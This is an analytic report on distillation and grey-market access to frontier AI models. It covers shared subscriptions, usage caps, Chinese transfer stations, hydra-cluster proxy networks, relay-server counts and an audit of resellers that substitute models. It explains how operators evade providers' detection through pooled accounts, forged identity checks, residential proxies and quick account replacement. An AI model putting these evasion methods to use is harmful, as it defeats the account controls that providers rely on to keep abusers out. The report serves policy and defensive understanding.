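A product may still route requests through its own servers when customers supply their own API keys. Raycast, a desktop productivity app, lets customers add keys for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but according to Raycast's *Bring Your Own Key*, the requests still go through Raycast's servers, which provide fallbacks and make final changes to the prompt. The model developer can bill the customer who owns the key, but it sees Raycast's network address and a prompt that Raycast has partly written.

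Those additions make extraction harder to recognise. A product may attach the same long instruction to every request, so thousands of unconnected users send largely identical text. Anthropic found some distillation campaigns through this kind of repetition. To tell a distiller from a popular app, it would have to compare the user-written parts of the prompts, and it would need identifiers to know which parts came from the same person.

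OpenAI advises product owners to make people register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID reduces the risk further. It also suggests limiting what users can type, for instance with a menu of approved choices. That is practical for a shop's customer-service bot but not for a coding assistant, whose users need to ask for almost anything.

Developers also rely on contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers and their users to follow its usage policy and regional restrictions. Customers must also answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their own identity and how they use the service. Anthropic can therefore check a company that makes a coding assistant, but it depends on that company for information about the programmers who use it.

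### OpenAI and Cursor

A model developer can end its contract with an intermediary it no longer trusts. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding assistant. SpaceX had agreed in June to buy Anysphere, the start-up that makes Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*.

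OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI made the decision because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, given past experience of Elon Musk's companies breaking contracts. It cites a breach by Twitter after Musk bought it, and Musk's admission under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor's users of distillation.

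Distillation may still be part of the background. The violation Musk admitted is probably xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models for Grok. After the purchase, a company that had already copied OpenAI's models would own a product with large-scale access to them. But OpenAI's statement doesn't make that argument directly, and its other example, Twitter, concerns a broken contract.

OpenAI's custom agreement with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, which it says gives the longest notice the contract allows, and won't supply future models in the meantime. Cursor's customers would have had no such notice if OpenAI had just blocked a key.

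OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the decision, since it sells a competing coding tool, Codex. In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the market research firm IDC describes access to models as a competitive weapon and says the withdrawal strengthens Codex. OpenAI's distrust of Musk's companies has a documented basis, but a developer that competes with its own customers will find it hard to show that safety or compliance was its only reason for cutting one off.

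Programmers will still be able to use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys, according to IDC. OpenAI would then have an account and a payment record for each programmer who does so, which it may not have had when Cursor was paying.

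## Shared premium subscriptions

A programmer who connects an API key to Cursor pays for every token, whereas a heavy user of a flat-price subscription can pay much less. Sharing one login among a group lowers the cost per person further.

### Why a flat price invites sharing

Developers can offer a flat price because many subscribers use far less than their full allowance, and their fees help cover the cost of heavy users. Five colleagues who each use $120 worth of tokens a month would pay $600 in total through the API, or $200 if they share one premium plan. Their combined usage looks to the developer like that of a single heavy user, though none of them is one individually.

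The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to monitor "subscription-to-usage ratios". One way to calculate such a ratio is to divide the list price of the tokens used by the fee:

ratio = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / subscription fee

Suppose a model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens through the API, and a subscriber on a $200 plan uses 200 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens in a month. Through the API, the input would cost $800 and the output $400, so the ratio of API cost to subscription price is 1,200 / 200 = 6. At a ratio of 1, the subscriber would have paid the same through the API.

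The prices and volumes in this example are assumptions, and the calculation ignores cached input. A coding tool resends much of the same text with every request, such as the earlier conversation and the open files, and developers often charge less for input their systems have recently processed. If 180 million of the input tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the total falls to $552 and the ratio to about 2.8. A developer that ignored caching could easily mistake one programmer for a group.

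A high ratio also doesn't mean that the developer loses money, because list prices normally include a profit. In the example, the developer loses money only if serving the tokens costs more than a sixth of their list price. Some subscribers have much higher ratios. Willison (2025) quotes an Anthropic announcement about a user who consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". If that means at least $20,000 in a month, the ratio was at least 100.

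For a distiller, the savings are large even at a ratio of 6. Twenty million output tokens is 20,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each. Eight such plans would supply 160,000 exchanges a month for $1,600, compared with $9,600 through the API. That is slightly more exchanges than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic hasn't said whether DeepSeek used subscriptions, and a real plan might not allow this much use.

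### Usage windows and weekly caps

Developers limit their losses by capping how much a subscriber can use. Anthropic traditionally counted use in five-hour windows. In December 2025, according to Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage*, a subscriber on the $200 plan could expect to send at least 900 short messages per window, or three a minute. Several people or a program could keep up that rate for five hours more easily than one person typing.

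Anthropic renamed its two most expensive individual plans on 30 October 2026. The $100 Max 5x plan became Max, and the $200 Max 20x plan became Ultra.

| Plan | Monthly price | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $17 | The standard amount | The standard amount |
| Max | $100 | 5 times Pro | 5 times Pro |
| Ultra | $200 | None, once Anthropic has verified the account | 10 times Pro |

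According to Anthropic, the weekly limit applies across all models, with a separate weekly limit for Fable. Under the old rules, the $200 plan gave 20 times Pro's allowance per window but 10 times Pro's allowance per week. A subscriber who used the full allowance in every window would therefore have reached the weekly limit in half as many windows as a Pro subscriber doing the same.

The larger plans offer no bulk discount on the weekly allowance. 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026) gives a price of $17 for the Pro plan, so ten Pro plans would cost $170 and provide the same total allowance as one Ultra plan. A group that shares Ultra saves money because it uses capacity that a single subscriber would probably leave unused.

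The five-hour usage limit used to make sharing inconvenient, because one busy colleague could lock everybody else out until it reset. Verified Ultra accounts no longer have this limit. Anthropic verifies them automatically using information such as payment history, according to 凤凰网科技's *Claude Ultra取消已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026). A long payment history is good evidence that the card is genuine, but it doesn't show how many people use the login. The check should be more effective against accounts just bought in bulk, since EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that newer accounts can keep the five-hour limit for a while.

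### Programs on a plan meant for a person

Subscribers can automate their requests. They can sign in to Claude Code with their Claude subscription, and its use then counts against the same limits as their conversations in the Claude app. The command `claude -p` carries out one instruction and exits, so a script can run it every morning to write a report. Developers can also use Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building software around Claude, to put the model inside a larger automated process.

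字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) explains that OpenClaw, a popular third-party automation tool, works through these two features. In early 2026, its users left it running day and night on their Claude plans.

Automation breaks the assumption behind the flat price even when nobody shares an account. A person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). A program that serves a whole team can send its requests through one person's login, and the model's developer may find this hard to distinguish from one person running several agents.

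### Bulk purchases and StepFun's account pools

AI companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk for their developers rely on the same economics as resellers who split a plan among strangers. The US agencies' most specific example is StepFun. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that StepFun used pools of employee accounts with "load-balanced sessions". According to *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026), this helped StepFun get around rate limits and raise its daily spending as the operation grew.

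Daily spending is an odd thing to mention for a flat-price plan, where extra use costs nothing until the subscriber reaches a cap. StepFun may have kept adding subscriptions or paid for extra use at API rates, or its pools may have included ordinary API accounts. Neither SecureWorld nor Paganini reports how many accounts StepFun had or how many people used each one, so it's hard to tell how much of the saving came from sharing.

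An account pool can also lower the ratio on each plan, but only by giving up some of the savings. Suppose a company needs $12,000 worth of tokens a month. With ten $200 plans it pays $2,000, and each account has a ratio of 6. With 20 plans it pays $4,000, and the ratio falls to 3. Lowering the ratio to 1 would take 60 plans, which would save nothing compared with the API. A company that buys subscriptions to save money therefore has to accept some accounts with high ratios, though these may not stand out from the accounts of programmers who use their plans heavily.

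### Signs of sharing and their innocent causes

A shared subscription gives the developer accurate information about the subscriber and very little about anyone else.

| Information | What the developer sees | What sharing hides |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One account holder | The other users' names and employers |
| Payment | One card and its history | Who reimburses the cardholder |
| Network origin | The address of each device that connects directly | Whether the devices belong to different people |
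| Content | Every prompt and reply at the time | Who wrote each prompt |
| Pattern over time | The account's total use | Each person's share of it |

According to Paganini's summary, the advisory lists several signs that could reveal the extra users, including logins from several network addresses and several "user agents", the labels that browsers and other programs use to identify themselves to a server. Five people on five laptops would produce both signs, but so would one person who reads Claude's answers on a phone, writes code at the office and leaves an agent running on a rented server. Phones also change address when they move between Wi-Fi and a mobile network. Two simultaneous sessions in distant cities look more suspicious, but one could still come from the subscriber's rented server.

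Activity at all hours can come from a team sharing an account across time zones or from a distillation program, but it is a weaker sign of either than it used to be, because a single subscriber may also leave long tasks running overnight. Anthropic said in 2025 that some of Claude Code's "biggest fans" ran it continuously in the background, and it now advertises this kind of use. *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封”* (梦瑶, 2026) lists long background work on reports, spreadsheets and presentations among Ultra's features.

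The agencies also tell developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use. A company that buys 50 plans for an existing pipeline has work ready for them on the first day, while most new subscribers take time to find uses for a model. However, someone who switches from a competitor mid-project or buys a second account for a deadline also has work ready. Strong models also make it easy to reach a limit. When Anthropic changed the Ultra plan, users joked that Fable 5.5 used up the five-hour allowance so quickly that the $200 plan was the only solution.

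CyberInsider adds enterprise-scale traffic from consumer subscriptions to the list. Here too, one person can generate a very large volume. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that one Meta employee used roughly 280 billion tokens in 30 days, while colleagues were competing for places on an internal leaderboard. Even at $0.40 per million tokens, a tenth of the input price in the earlier example, that would cost $112,000. Meta's employees weren't sharing a $200 plan, and current caps would presumably prevent such heavy use on one, but the case shows that volume is poor evidence of how many people use an account.

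Legitimate business use can produce several of these signs at once. Paganini warns that organisations with many developers could trigger false alarms, and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) concludes that volume alone doesn't establish malicious activity. A model developer has to combine the signs and compare accounts to tell a shared plan from a legitimate one with heavy use.

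### How developers have tightened and loosened the rules

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly usage caps that would begin on 28 August and that it estimated would affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. In an email to users, reproduced in the online discussion *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, it blamed account sharing, reselling and constant background use for straining capacity. Max subscribers who reached the cap could buy more usage at API rates, according to Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps*.

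The caps were generous. Anthropic told most subscribers on the $100 plan to expect 140 to 280 hours a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and 15 to 35 hours with the more expensive Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so a subscriber could reach the upper Sonnet figure only by running several sessions at once. A cap limits how much Anthropic can lose on one account, but a group can still share all the usage it allows.

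Anthropic next restricted which programs could use a subscription. According to 字母榜, a server change it made in early 2026 suddenly stopped OpenClaw and several other outside tools from working. In mid-February it revised its terms to limit subscription logins to Claude Code and the Claude app, and on 4 April it banned outside agent tools from its plans, citing an "outsized strain" on its systems. By one estimate, more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations were running at the time.

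字母榜 says Claude subscriptions were unlimited when OpenClaw became popular, but weekly caps had already been in force for months. Even with caps, total use rises if far more subscribers start to reach them.

The rules confused paying customers. In February an Anthropic employee said that personal use of the Agent SDK on a Max plan was fine, but that anybody building a business on it should use an API key. PiunikaWeb (2026) also quotes a subscriber who said Anthropic had banned him for using Claude Code to make an app that tracked his usage, just after he renewed for 12 months. Anthropic's side of that case isn't public, but a company that looks for automated use will catch some hobbyists.

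In May, Anthropic offered a compromise under which use of the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and outside tools would draw on a separate monthly credit from 15 June. The credit would be $20 on the Pro plan, $100 on the $100 plan and $200 on the $200 plan. Zed, which makes a code editor that works with Claude, told its users that subscribers could pay API rates once the credit ran out.

The change was a free extra for subscribers who rarely ran programs, but a large cut for heavy users of agents. On the two more expensive plans the credit equalled the fee, so programs on a $200 plan could use at most $200 worth of tokens, a ratio of 1, compared with 6 in the example above. Critics called the announcement "gaslighting", and some said they were moving to OpenAI's Codex. The change would also have removed most of the reason to distil through a subscription, since a distiller needs a program to send its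 prompts.

Anthropic withdrew the plan about two hours after it took effect. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that these programs still draw on the normal subscription limits. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans, this time without removing any existing benefits.

Sharing and automation don't explain all of these limits. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reduced the five-hour allowance during the busiest hours, and one of its engineers attributed the change to growing demand, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*. In May, Anthropic reversed that reduction and doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits, crediting a deal for computing capacity with SpaceX and other recent agreements. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* raises the possibility that capacity problems were behind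 the company's treatment of programmers. The timing supports this explanation, since Anthropic would have had no reason to ease limits aimed mainly at sharing when new chips became available.

Anthropic also raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 percent in a temporary promotion that began in May. On 14 September it replaced the promotion with a permanent 25 percent increase over the old standard limits, which left subscribers with 17 percent less than they had during the promotion. Reece (2026) complained that he had to read the announcement several times before he realised it was bad news.

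Google had a similar dispute over its Ultra plan. In *Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, subscribers to Antigravity, Google's coding tool, complained that their quota for Claude models had stopped refreshing every five hours. Google then changed the plan's description from "No weekly rate limit" to "Highest weekly rate limits".

To compete, OpenAI doubled the usage allowance on its $100, $200 and $500 Pro plans in late October 2026, a day before Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts. These offers attract programmers who run agents all day, and they also make a single plan large enough for more people to share.

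## Transfer stations and the proxy networks behind them

A transfer station sells strangers the kind of shared access that colleagues get by sharing a Claude plan. Its operator combines subscriptions with any other accounts they can get. Most of the trade is in China, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models.

Suppose a programmer in Chengdu wants to use Claude Code. She pays a station in yuan through Alipay and receives one of the station's own keys. Her coding tool sends its requests to the station's server, which is outside China. The server checks her balance, chooses an account from its pool, replaces her key with that account's and passes the request to Anthropic. Claude's reply returns by the same route. She never opens an account with Anthropic, so she doesn't need a VPN or a foreign card.

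Anthropic can cancel the account's key but not hers. If it does, the station uses another account for her next request, and she may not notice.

### From account merchants to customers

Qian (2026) describes the trade as a chain in which most participants never deal with each other directly. She relies on public discussions, desk research and informal conversations, so her account is better evidence of how the trade works than of its size.

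The chain begins with merchants who register accounts in bulk or buy them. They depend on specialists who supply the foreign phone numbers needed at sign-up, others who provide payment cards, and reverse engineers who study Anthropic's software to find out when its detection methods have changed. A columnist for ZDNet Korea, 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, adds that some merchants reuse email addresses and identity data from earlier cryptocurrency or e-commerce businesses, and pay with cards funded in USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar.

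Identity checks have created another job in the supply chain. Some suppliers pass the checks with forged documents or deepfakes, and Qian says others send agents to poorer countries to recruit people who will complete them in person. She compares this with the black market around Worldcoin, a project that registered people by scanning their irises, where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. People who sell a face scan for a Claude account may later find it linked to a fraudulent bank account.

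The transfer station, in the middle, takes payments, forwards requests and manages the account pool. Its operator has to spread the load, retire accounts before Anthropic flags them, and adapt when Anthropic changes its detection. A typical station holds tens or hundreds of Claude accounts, according to 안.

The customers include individual programmers, companies that use Claude for internal work, and developers who build it into their own apps. Others are secondary resellers who buy access wholesale and sell it in small amounts on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. A request may therefore pass through an app and two resellers before it reaches Anthropic.

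The chain is hard to shut down because almost nobody runs all of it. If Anthropic identifies a station and closes its accounts, the merchants can supply another station and the customers can move there.

At least one laboratory, MiniMax, may have built part of the proxy economy itself. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service that sold only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not even MiniMax's own. 안, who reports this detail, discloses that he helps MiniMax enter the Korean market. Qian thinks the White House and Anthropic wrongly assume that laboratories built the whole proxy economy. Her criticism fits the White House better than Anthropic, whose February post describes commercial resellers that also serve unrelated customers.

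### Selling in the open

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, a Lawfare investigation (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026), describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants spend their days selling access to Claude, ChatGPT and other American models. They advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

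The number of tenants probably comes from The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which reported in October that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants were in this business, based on one occupant's account. According to 안, The Information also estimated that China has thousands to tens of thousands of resellers, a range too wide to show much about the size of the trade.

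The sellers compete much like ordinary shops. Public lists rank the better-known stations by price and reliability. An investigation by Matt Lenhard, quoted by the link blogger skybrian, found price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes, which pay people to bring in customers. Some sellers outside China work in similar ways. *Free tokens for sale*, by the login security company Okta, found that illicit sellers may offer customer support when a developer shuts down an account.

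Sellers also package access differently from the developers. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes subscription accounts, bundles of tokens and bundles of requests. Each request in a request bundle can use any number of tokens, which suits programmers whose tools send whole folders of code and would equally suit a distiller who wanted very long answers.

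The stations are also irregular under Chinese law. Qian explains that anyone offering an AI service in China must register it and pass a security assessment. Small stations mostly escape punishment for ignoring these rules, but the risk rises as they grow, which may be one reason the market has so many small sellers. In May, Qian thought the government had little interest in keeping developers away from American models. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in June the Ministry of State Security warned developers that relay platforms could leak or trade their data.

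### How a tenth of the official price can pay

A station usually charges about 1 yuan (roughly 14 cents) for tokens that cost $1 from Anthropic. Qian puts the usual discount at 70 to 90 percent and says a few prices are as low as 5 percent of the official rate.

Chinese developers explain the prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals", which refers to three ways a station can make money. It resells access that it obtained cheaply, and it may also pass off a cheaper model as the one the customer ordered or sell transcripts of customers' exchanges.

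Cheap access comes from several sources. Qian lists free credits, unused quota, corporate and educational discounts, and subscriptions divided among many users. She considers these more innocent than accounts bought with stolen cards. Willison (2026), summarizing Lenhard's investigation, adds chargebacks and other companies' unprotected support chatbots. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, adds hijacked accounts.

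| Source of access | Main cost to the supplier | What the developer has on record |
|---|---|---|
| Free credit for new accounts, $5 at Anthropic | A phone number and an identity | A new customer who has paid nothing |
| Somebody else's unused quota | A payment to the owner | A genuine customer |
| Corporate or educational discounts | A reduced fee | A company or an educational user |
| A $200 subscription split among customers | $200 a month | One subscriber with heavy use |
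| Stolen cards, or charges the buyer later reverses | Close to nothing | A payment that looks valid at first |
| Hijacked accounts | The price of the stolen login or key | A genuine customer, who receives the bill |
| Another company's support chatbot | Close to nothing | That company's own traffic |

Free credit can't supply a large extraction campaign. At the peak of Anthropic's Alibaba case, accounts averaged up to about 850 exchanges a day. Even at one cent per exchange, that would use up $5 of credit in less than a day. Bulk registration is more useful for serving programmers with modest needs, or for testing accounts before funding them.

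Subscriptions provide far more. If a $200 plan yields $1,200 worth of tokens a month, as in the earlier example, each dollar's worth costs the station about 17 cents, and selling it for 1 yuan would lose 3 cents. To break even, the station would need more than $1,400 worth of tokens from each plan, which is possible if dozens of customers use the plan day and night. It could also mix in cheaper accounts. If half of its tokens came from plans at 17 cents and half from stolen cards at almost nothing, the average cost would be about 8.5 cents and the station would make a profit.

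Nobody outside the trade knows how much of the supply comes from each source, and Qian says the share from stolen or fraudulent cards is hard to verify. The breakdown matters for policy because Anthropic could reduce the supply from subscriptions by changing its plans, whereas stopping stolen cards is mainly a job for banks and payment companies.

The discount is also smaller than it looks, because a station that moves a customer between accounts usually loses the caching discount on repeated text. In the earlier subscription example, a month's work cost $552 through the API with caching and $1,200 without it. A station charging 14 percent of the uncached price would collect $168, or 30 percent of the $552 a direct customer would pay. That is still cheap, and a programmer in China can't lawfully buy at the official price.

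### Hydra clusters

Anthropic calls the largest of these arrangements "hydra clusters". They are proxy networks whose fraudulent accounts are spread across Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, another takes its place. The network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described in February was a hydra cluster.

Using several pathways protects the network from being shut down by any one company. If Anthropic closed all of the network's API accounts at once, the station could send its customers' requests to accounts on Bedrock, which only AWS can close. AWS would first have to find out which of its customers belonged to the network.

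Suppliers replace banned proxies and accounts quickly. Qian says they can set up a new proxy within hours of a ban, and 안 reports that specialists promise a new account within 24 hours. If Anthropic banned 1,000 accounts a day from a network of 20,000, and suppliers took a full day to replace each one, about 5 percent of the accounts would be missing at any moment, which customers would hardly notice.

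Bans can raise the operator's costs even when a replacement account keeps customers connected. If Anthropic bans a $200 subscription after a week without a refund, and customers have used about $300 worth of tokens, each dollar's worth has cost the station 67 cents instead of 17. Faster bans could therefore make subscriptions a poor source of access, but they would have much less effect on accounts that cost almost nothing.

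Prices in May suggest that Anthropic's bans weren't having this effect on a large scale. Either paid accounts lasted long enough to be profitable, or enough of the supply was so cheap that losing it hardly mattered. Operators may also have accepted a loss on access because they earned money from the transcripts. Several Chinese developers said publicly that the transcripts were the real business, but by May Qian had found no proof that operators were systematically making money from them.

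### What reaches the developer

A station's operator can see much more about a customer than the developer can.

| Information | What the operator has | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A username or contact details, often unverified | The name on a pooled account, which may be false, stolen or borrowed |
| Payment | A WeChat or Alipay payment | The account supplier's card, a free credit or a victim's bill |
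| Network origin | The address the customer connects from | The address of the station's server or of another proxy |
| Content | Every prompt and reply | Every prompt and reply on the developer's own API, but none on Bedrock |
| Pattern over time | Everything the customer sends through the station | Pieces of many customers' use, spread over many accounts |

With a transfer station, the developer's ability to identify users suffers most. A developer can ask an aggregator who sent a request, and the aggregator has a contract and a reputation to protect, but a transfer station has no reason to answer. Even a thorough check of the pooled account may identify only a person in another country who sold a selfie for use in identity verification.

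The network address is also less useful than it was on the developer's own API. A request from a rented server in a data centre might attract attention, so some stations buy residential proxies, which pass traffic through home internet connections. The request then appears to come from a household in a permitted country.

A developer that runs the model itself can still see the content of requests sent through a transfer station. Claude still runs on Anthropic's machines or a cloud partner's, and Anthropic can refuse a dangerous request on its own API whoever sent it. Qian therefore goes too far when she writes that American companies don't control inference (running the model) for people who use a station. But Anthropic does lose the ability to connect a request with a person and keep that person out afterwards.

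She is right that this problem extends beyond distillation. Developers treat account suspension as a safeguard against people who want help with a biological weapon, but a station's customer can keep access through any number of suspensions. A patient attacker could also divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking parts and send each through a different account.

Mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests does the most to hide the pattern of requests over time. Suppose a laboratory sends 200,000 prompts a day through a network of 20,000 accounts, or ten per account. If other customers send 190 requests a day through each account, distillation makes up 5 percent of the account's traffic, and the rest comes from ordinary programmers asking for help. Someone at Anthropic who reviewed one account would probably conclude that it belonged to a small software company.

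Pooling accounts leaves its own traces. When a station moves a programmer to a new account halfway through a task, the coding tool resends the earlier conversation, so the same text arrives from two accounts. The model developer could link them by comparing the prompts, if it still had both.

### Counting the relay servers

The best public measurement of this infrastructure comes from Team Cymru, a security company that studies internet traffic. It looked for relays, its word for servers that pool AI accounts and give customers their own keys. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data.

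The headline uses a later total. Markovic says the number "later grew to more than 80,000" but doesn't give the period or say whether the total still includes relays that had shut down. Including them could raise it a lot, because small stations open and close often. Cimpanu (2026), in *Team Cymru unmasks shady Chinese proxy network*, reported 10,000 servers from the same research on the same day. The lower figure is safer to use because it has a stated period and a breakdown.

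Neither figure is a count of businesses, since one operator may run many relays and some relays may serve only a few friends. Qian found that some Chinese developers had built their own proxies for Claude Code so that strangers wouldn't see their prompts. Team Cymru saw just over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to one group of 304 relays on American servers, or about 13 addresses per relay. An address can represent one person or a whole office, but the low average suggests that many of these relays were small.

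The scan may also have missed much of the market. Of the first 10,867 relays, 9,456 ran one open-source program, 1,353 ran its predecessor, and 58 ran something else. But Lenhard found that resellers mostly use two other programs, which Willison describes as legitimate tools for spreading requests over several accounts. If both are right, Lenhard looked mainly at a part of the trade that Team Cymru didn't count. A scan for the two programs Lenhard identified would also pick up companies using them lawfully with their own accounts.

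The program on most of the relays can bill each user separately and let a subscription be used like an API. Programmers have copied its code more than 8,000 times to make their own versions. Its page lists 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 that sell access to models through relays, seven that sell residential proxies and two that sell AI accounts. Qian describes these as separate trades, and they all advertise on the page to the same operators.

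Team Cymru found the relays on 457 hosting networks, and no single company hosted more than about 11 percent of them. Removing every relay at the largest host would therefore leave almost nine in ten online.

The traffic figures are harder to interpret. Over eight days in late August, the Chinese and Hong Kong addresses sent about 14 terabytes to the 304 relays and received more than 7 terabytes from them. Seventeen relays connected directly to Anthropic's API, sending it about 81 gigabytes and receiving about 1.4 gigabytes, a ratio of 58 to 1.

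Markovic says the volume sent to Anthropic could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. But the ratio of data sent to data received isn't by itself a sign of distillation. A distiller who asks short questions to collect long chains of thought would receive far more text per question than this. Coding tools send much more than they receive because they keep resending earlier text. However, a laboratory collecting coding sessions would produce the same pattern as a programmer, and Team Cymru couldn't see the prompts or replies.

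The seventeen relays could still have supplied a useful training set. At roughly four bytes per token, 1.4 gigabytes of uncompressed text would hold at most about 350 million tokens. That is enough for 350,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each, more than twice the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. A few hundred programmers could also produce the same volume in a week of work.

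Most of the traffic in the larger group evidently went somewhere else. Even if all seventeen relays belonged to that group, they sent Anthropic less than 1 percent of what customers sent to the 304. The other relays may have used OpenAI or another developer, a cloud provider, or a second proxy on the way to Anthropic. Team Cymru gave the affected AI companies the relays' addresses, which would help them find accounts that connect directly. That search would miss a relay that sends its requests through somebody's home connection.

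### The people who want a coding assistant

Most of the buyers reporters and researchers have described aren't trying to train a model. In May, ten people in their twenties met in a living room near Hangzhou to learn to build websites and apps with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They included engineers, designers and influencers, some of whom called themselves one-person companies. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution*, a 2026 magazine feature, describes their first lesson as "putting up the ladder", slang for the VPNs and relays that get around OpenAI's block on China.

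Professionals use the same routes. The reporter for WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* met academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code and were eager to try each new release. The article gives no market statistics on this point. In her acknowledgements, Qian thanks her VPN for letting her use Claude from mainland China through Singapore.

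In April 2026, Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world. Qian clearly suspects that some of those users were in China. Singapore's many technology companies and well-paid workforce could also explain the ranking, so it is only weak evidence of use from China. It also doesn't distinguish VPN users from transfer station customers.

These users have few lawful alternatives, because Anthropic and OpenAI won't sell to them. According to Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, China has also blocked or restricted the American models, though its government has explicitly banned only ChatGPT. The low price also attracts people who might otherwise have settled for a Chinese model.

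Ordinary developers almost certainly outnumber the laboratories among the stations' customers, but neither Anthropic nor Team Cymru has published the developers' share of the traffic. Although Anthropic knows how much traffic it attributed to each laboratory, it hasn't said how much the same proxy networks carried for everyone else.

Team Cymru's figure of 14 terabytes over eight days, divided among 4,000 addresses, is about 440 megabytes per address per day. If a coding tool sends 100,000 tokens of files and conversation with each request, or about 400 kilobytes, that is roughly 1,100 requests a day, which one programmer with a busy agent could produce. About 2,700 such programmers would match the nearly 3 million exchanges a day that Anthropic reports for Alibaba at its peak. The stations could easily have that many customers, so ordinary use may well exceed even the largest known campaign.

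The average doesn't show how traffic was distributed across the addresses. If ten of the 4,000 addresses had each sent 100 gigabytes a day, they would have accounted for more than half the total, and the other 3,990 could still have belonged to students and freelancers. Lenhard's investigation lists cheap tokens, regional restrictions and distillation as the three main reasons people buy, but the passages skybrian quotes don't quantify any of them.

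## What resellers deliver and what they keep

A transfer station's server handles every request and reply in readable form. Its operator can therefore send a request to a different model from the one the customer chose and keep a copy of the exchange, while the customer sees only a model's name, a price and an answer.

### An audit of unofficial services

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether resellers supply the models they advertise. It studied "shadow APIs", which it defines as services that sell access through their own keys, get around regional restrictions and don't disclose where they send requests. Transfer stations fit this definition, but OpenRouter and the cloud providers don't.

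To find the services, the team started with 2,113 papers with released code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of these, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that called the same services, and repeated the search with each new service it found. In total, it found 17 services and 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing.

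The researchers tested the models of only three proxies, though Qian writes that they audited 17. They chose the three for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, and labelled them A, E and H. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each proxy, 24 combinations in all. Claude wasn't among the models, so the audit can't show how often proxies replace Claude with another model.

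### Recognising a model by its answers

Asking a model for its name doesn't settle which model it is, as Kimi K3 showed when it introduced itself as Claude. The team instead used LLMmap, a program that sends a model a set of specially designed questions and converts the answers into a list of numbers. LLMmap compares this list with the lists for models it already knows. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the numbers for the unknown model, and b₁, b₂ and so on are those for a known one, the distance between them is

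D = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …).

The known model with the smallest distance is the match. LLMmap can't correctly name a model that isn't in its database.

To measure the error rate, the team set up six services of its own, three honest and three that secretly used another model. LLMmap was correct 96 percent of the time. It wrongly flagged an honest service in 3 percent of tests and missed a substitution in 5 percent. A second method, Model Equality Testing, tests whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model, without identifying the model. It had a similar false alarm rate, 4.67 percent, but missed 18.67 percent of substitutions.

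LLMmap's real error rate is probably higher than this test showed. The team modelled its three fake services on substitutions that LLMmap had already reported in the market, so all the replacement models were in LLMmap's database, whereas a real operator might use one that isn't.

### What the three services supplied

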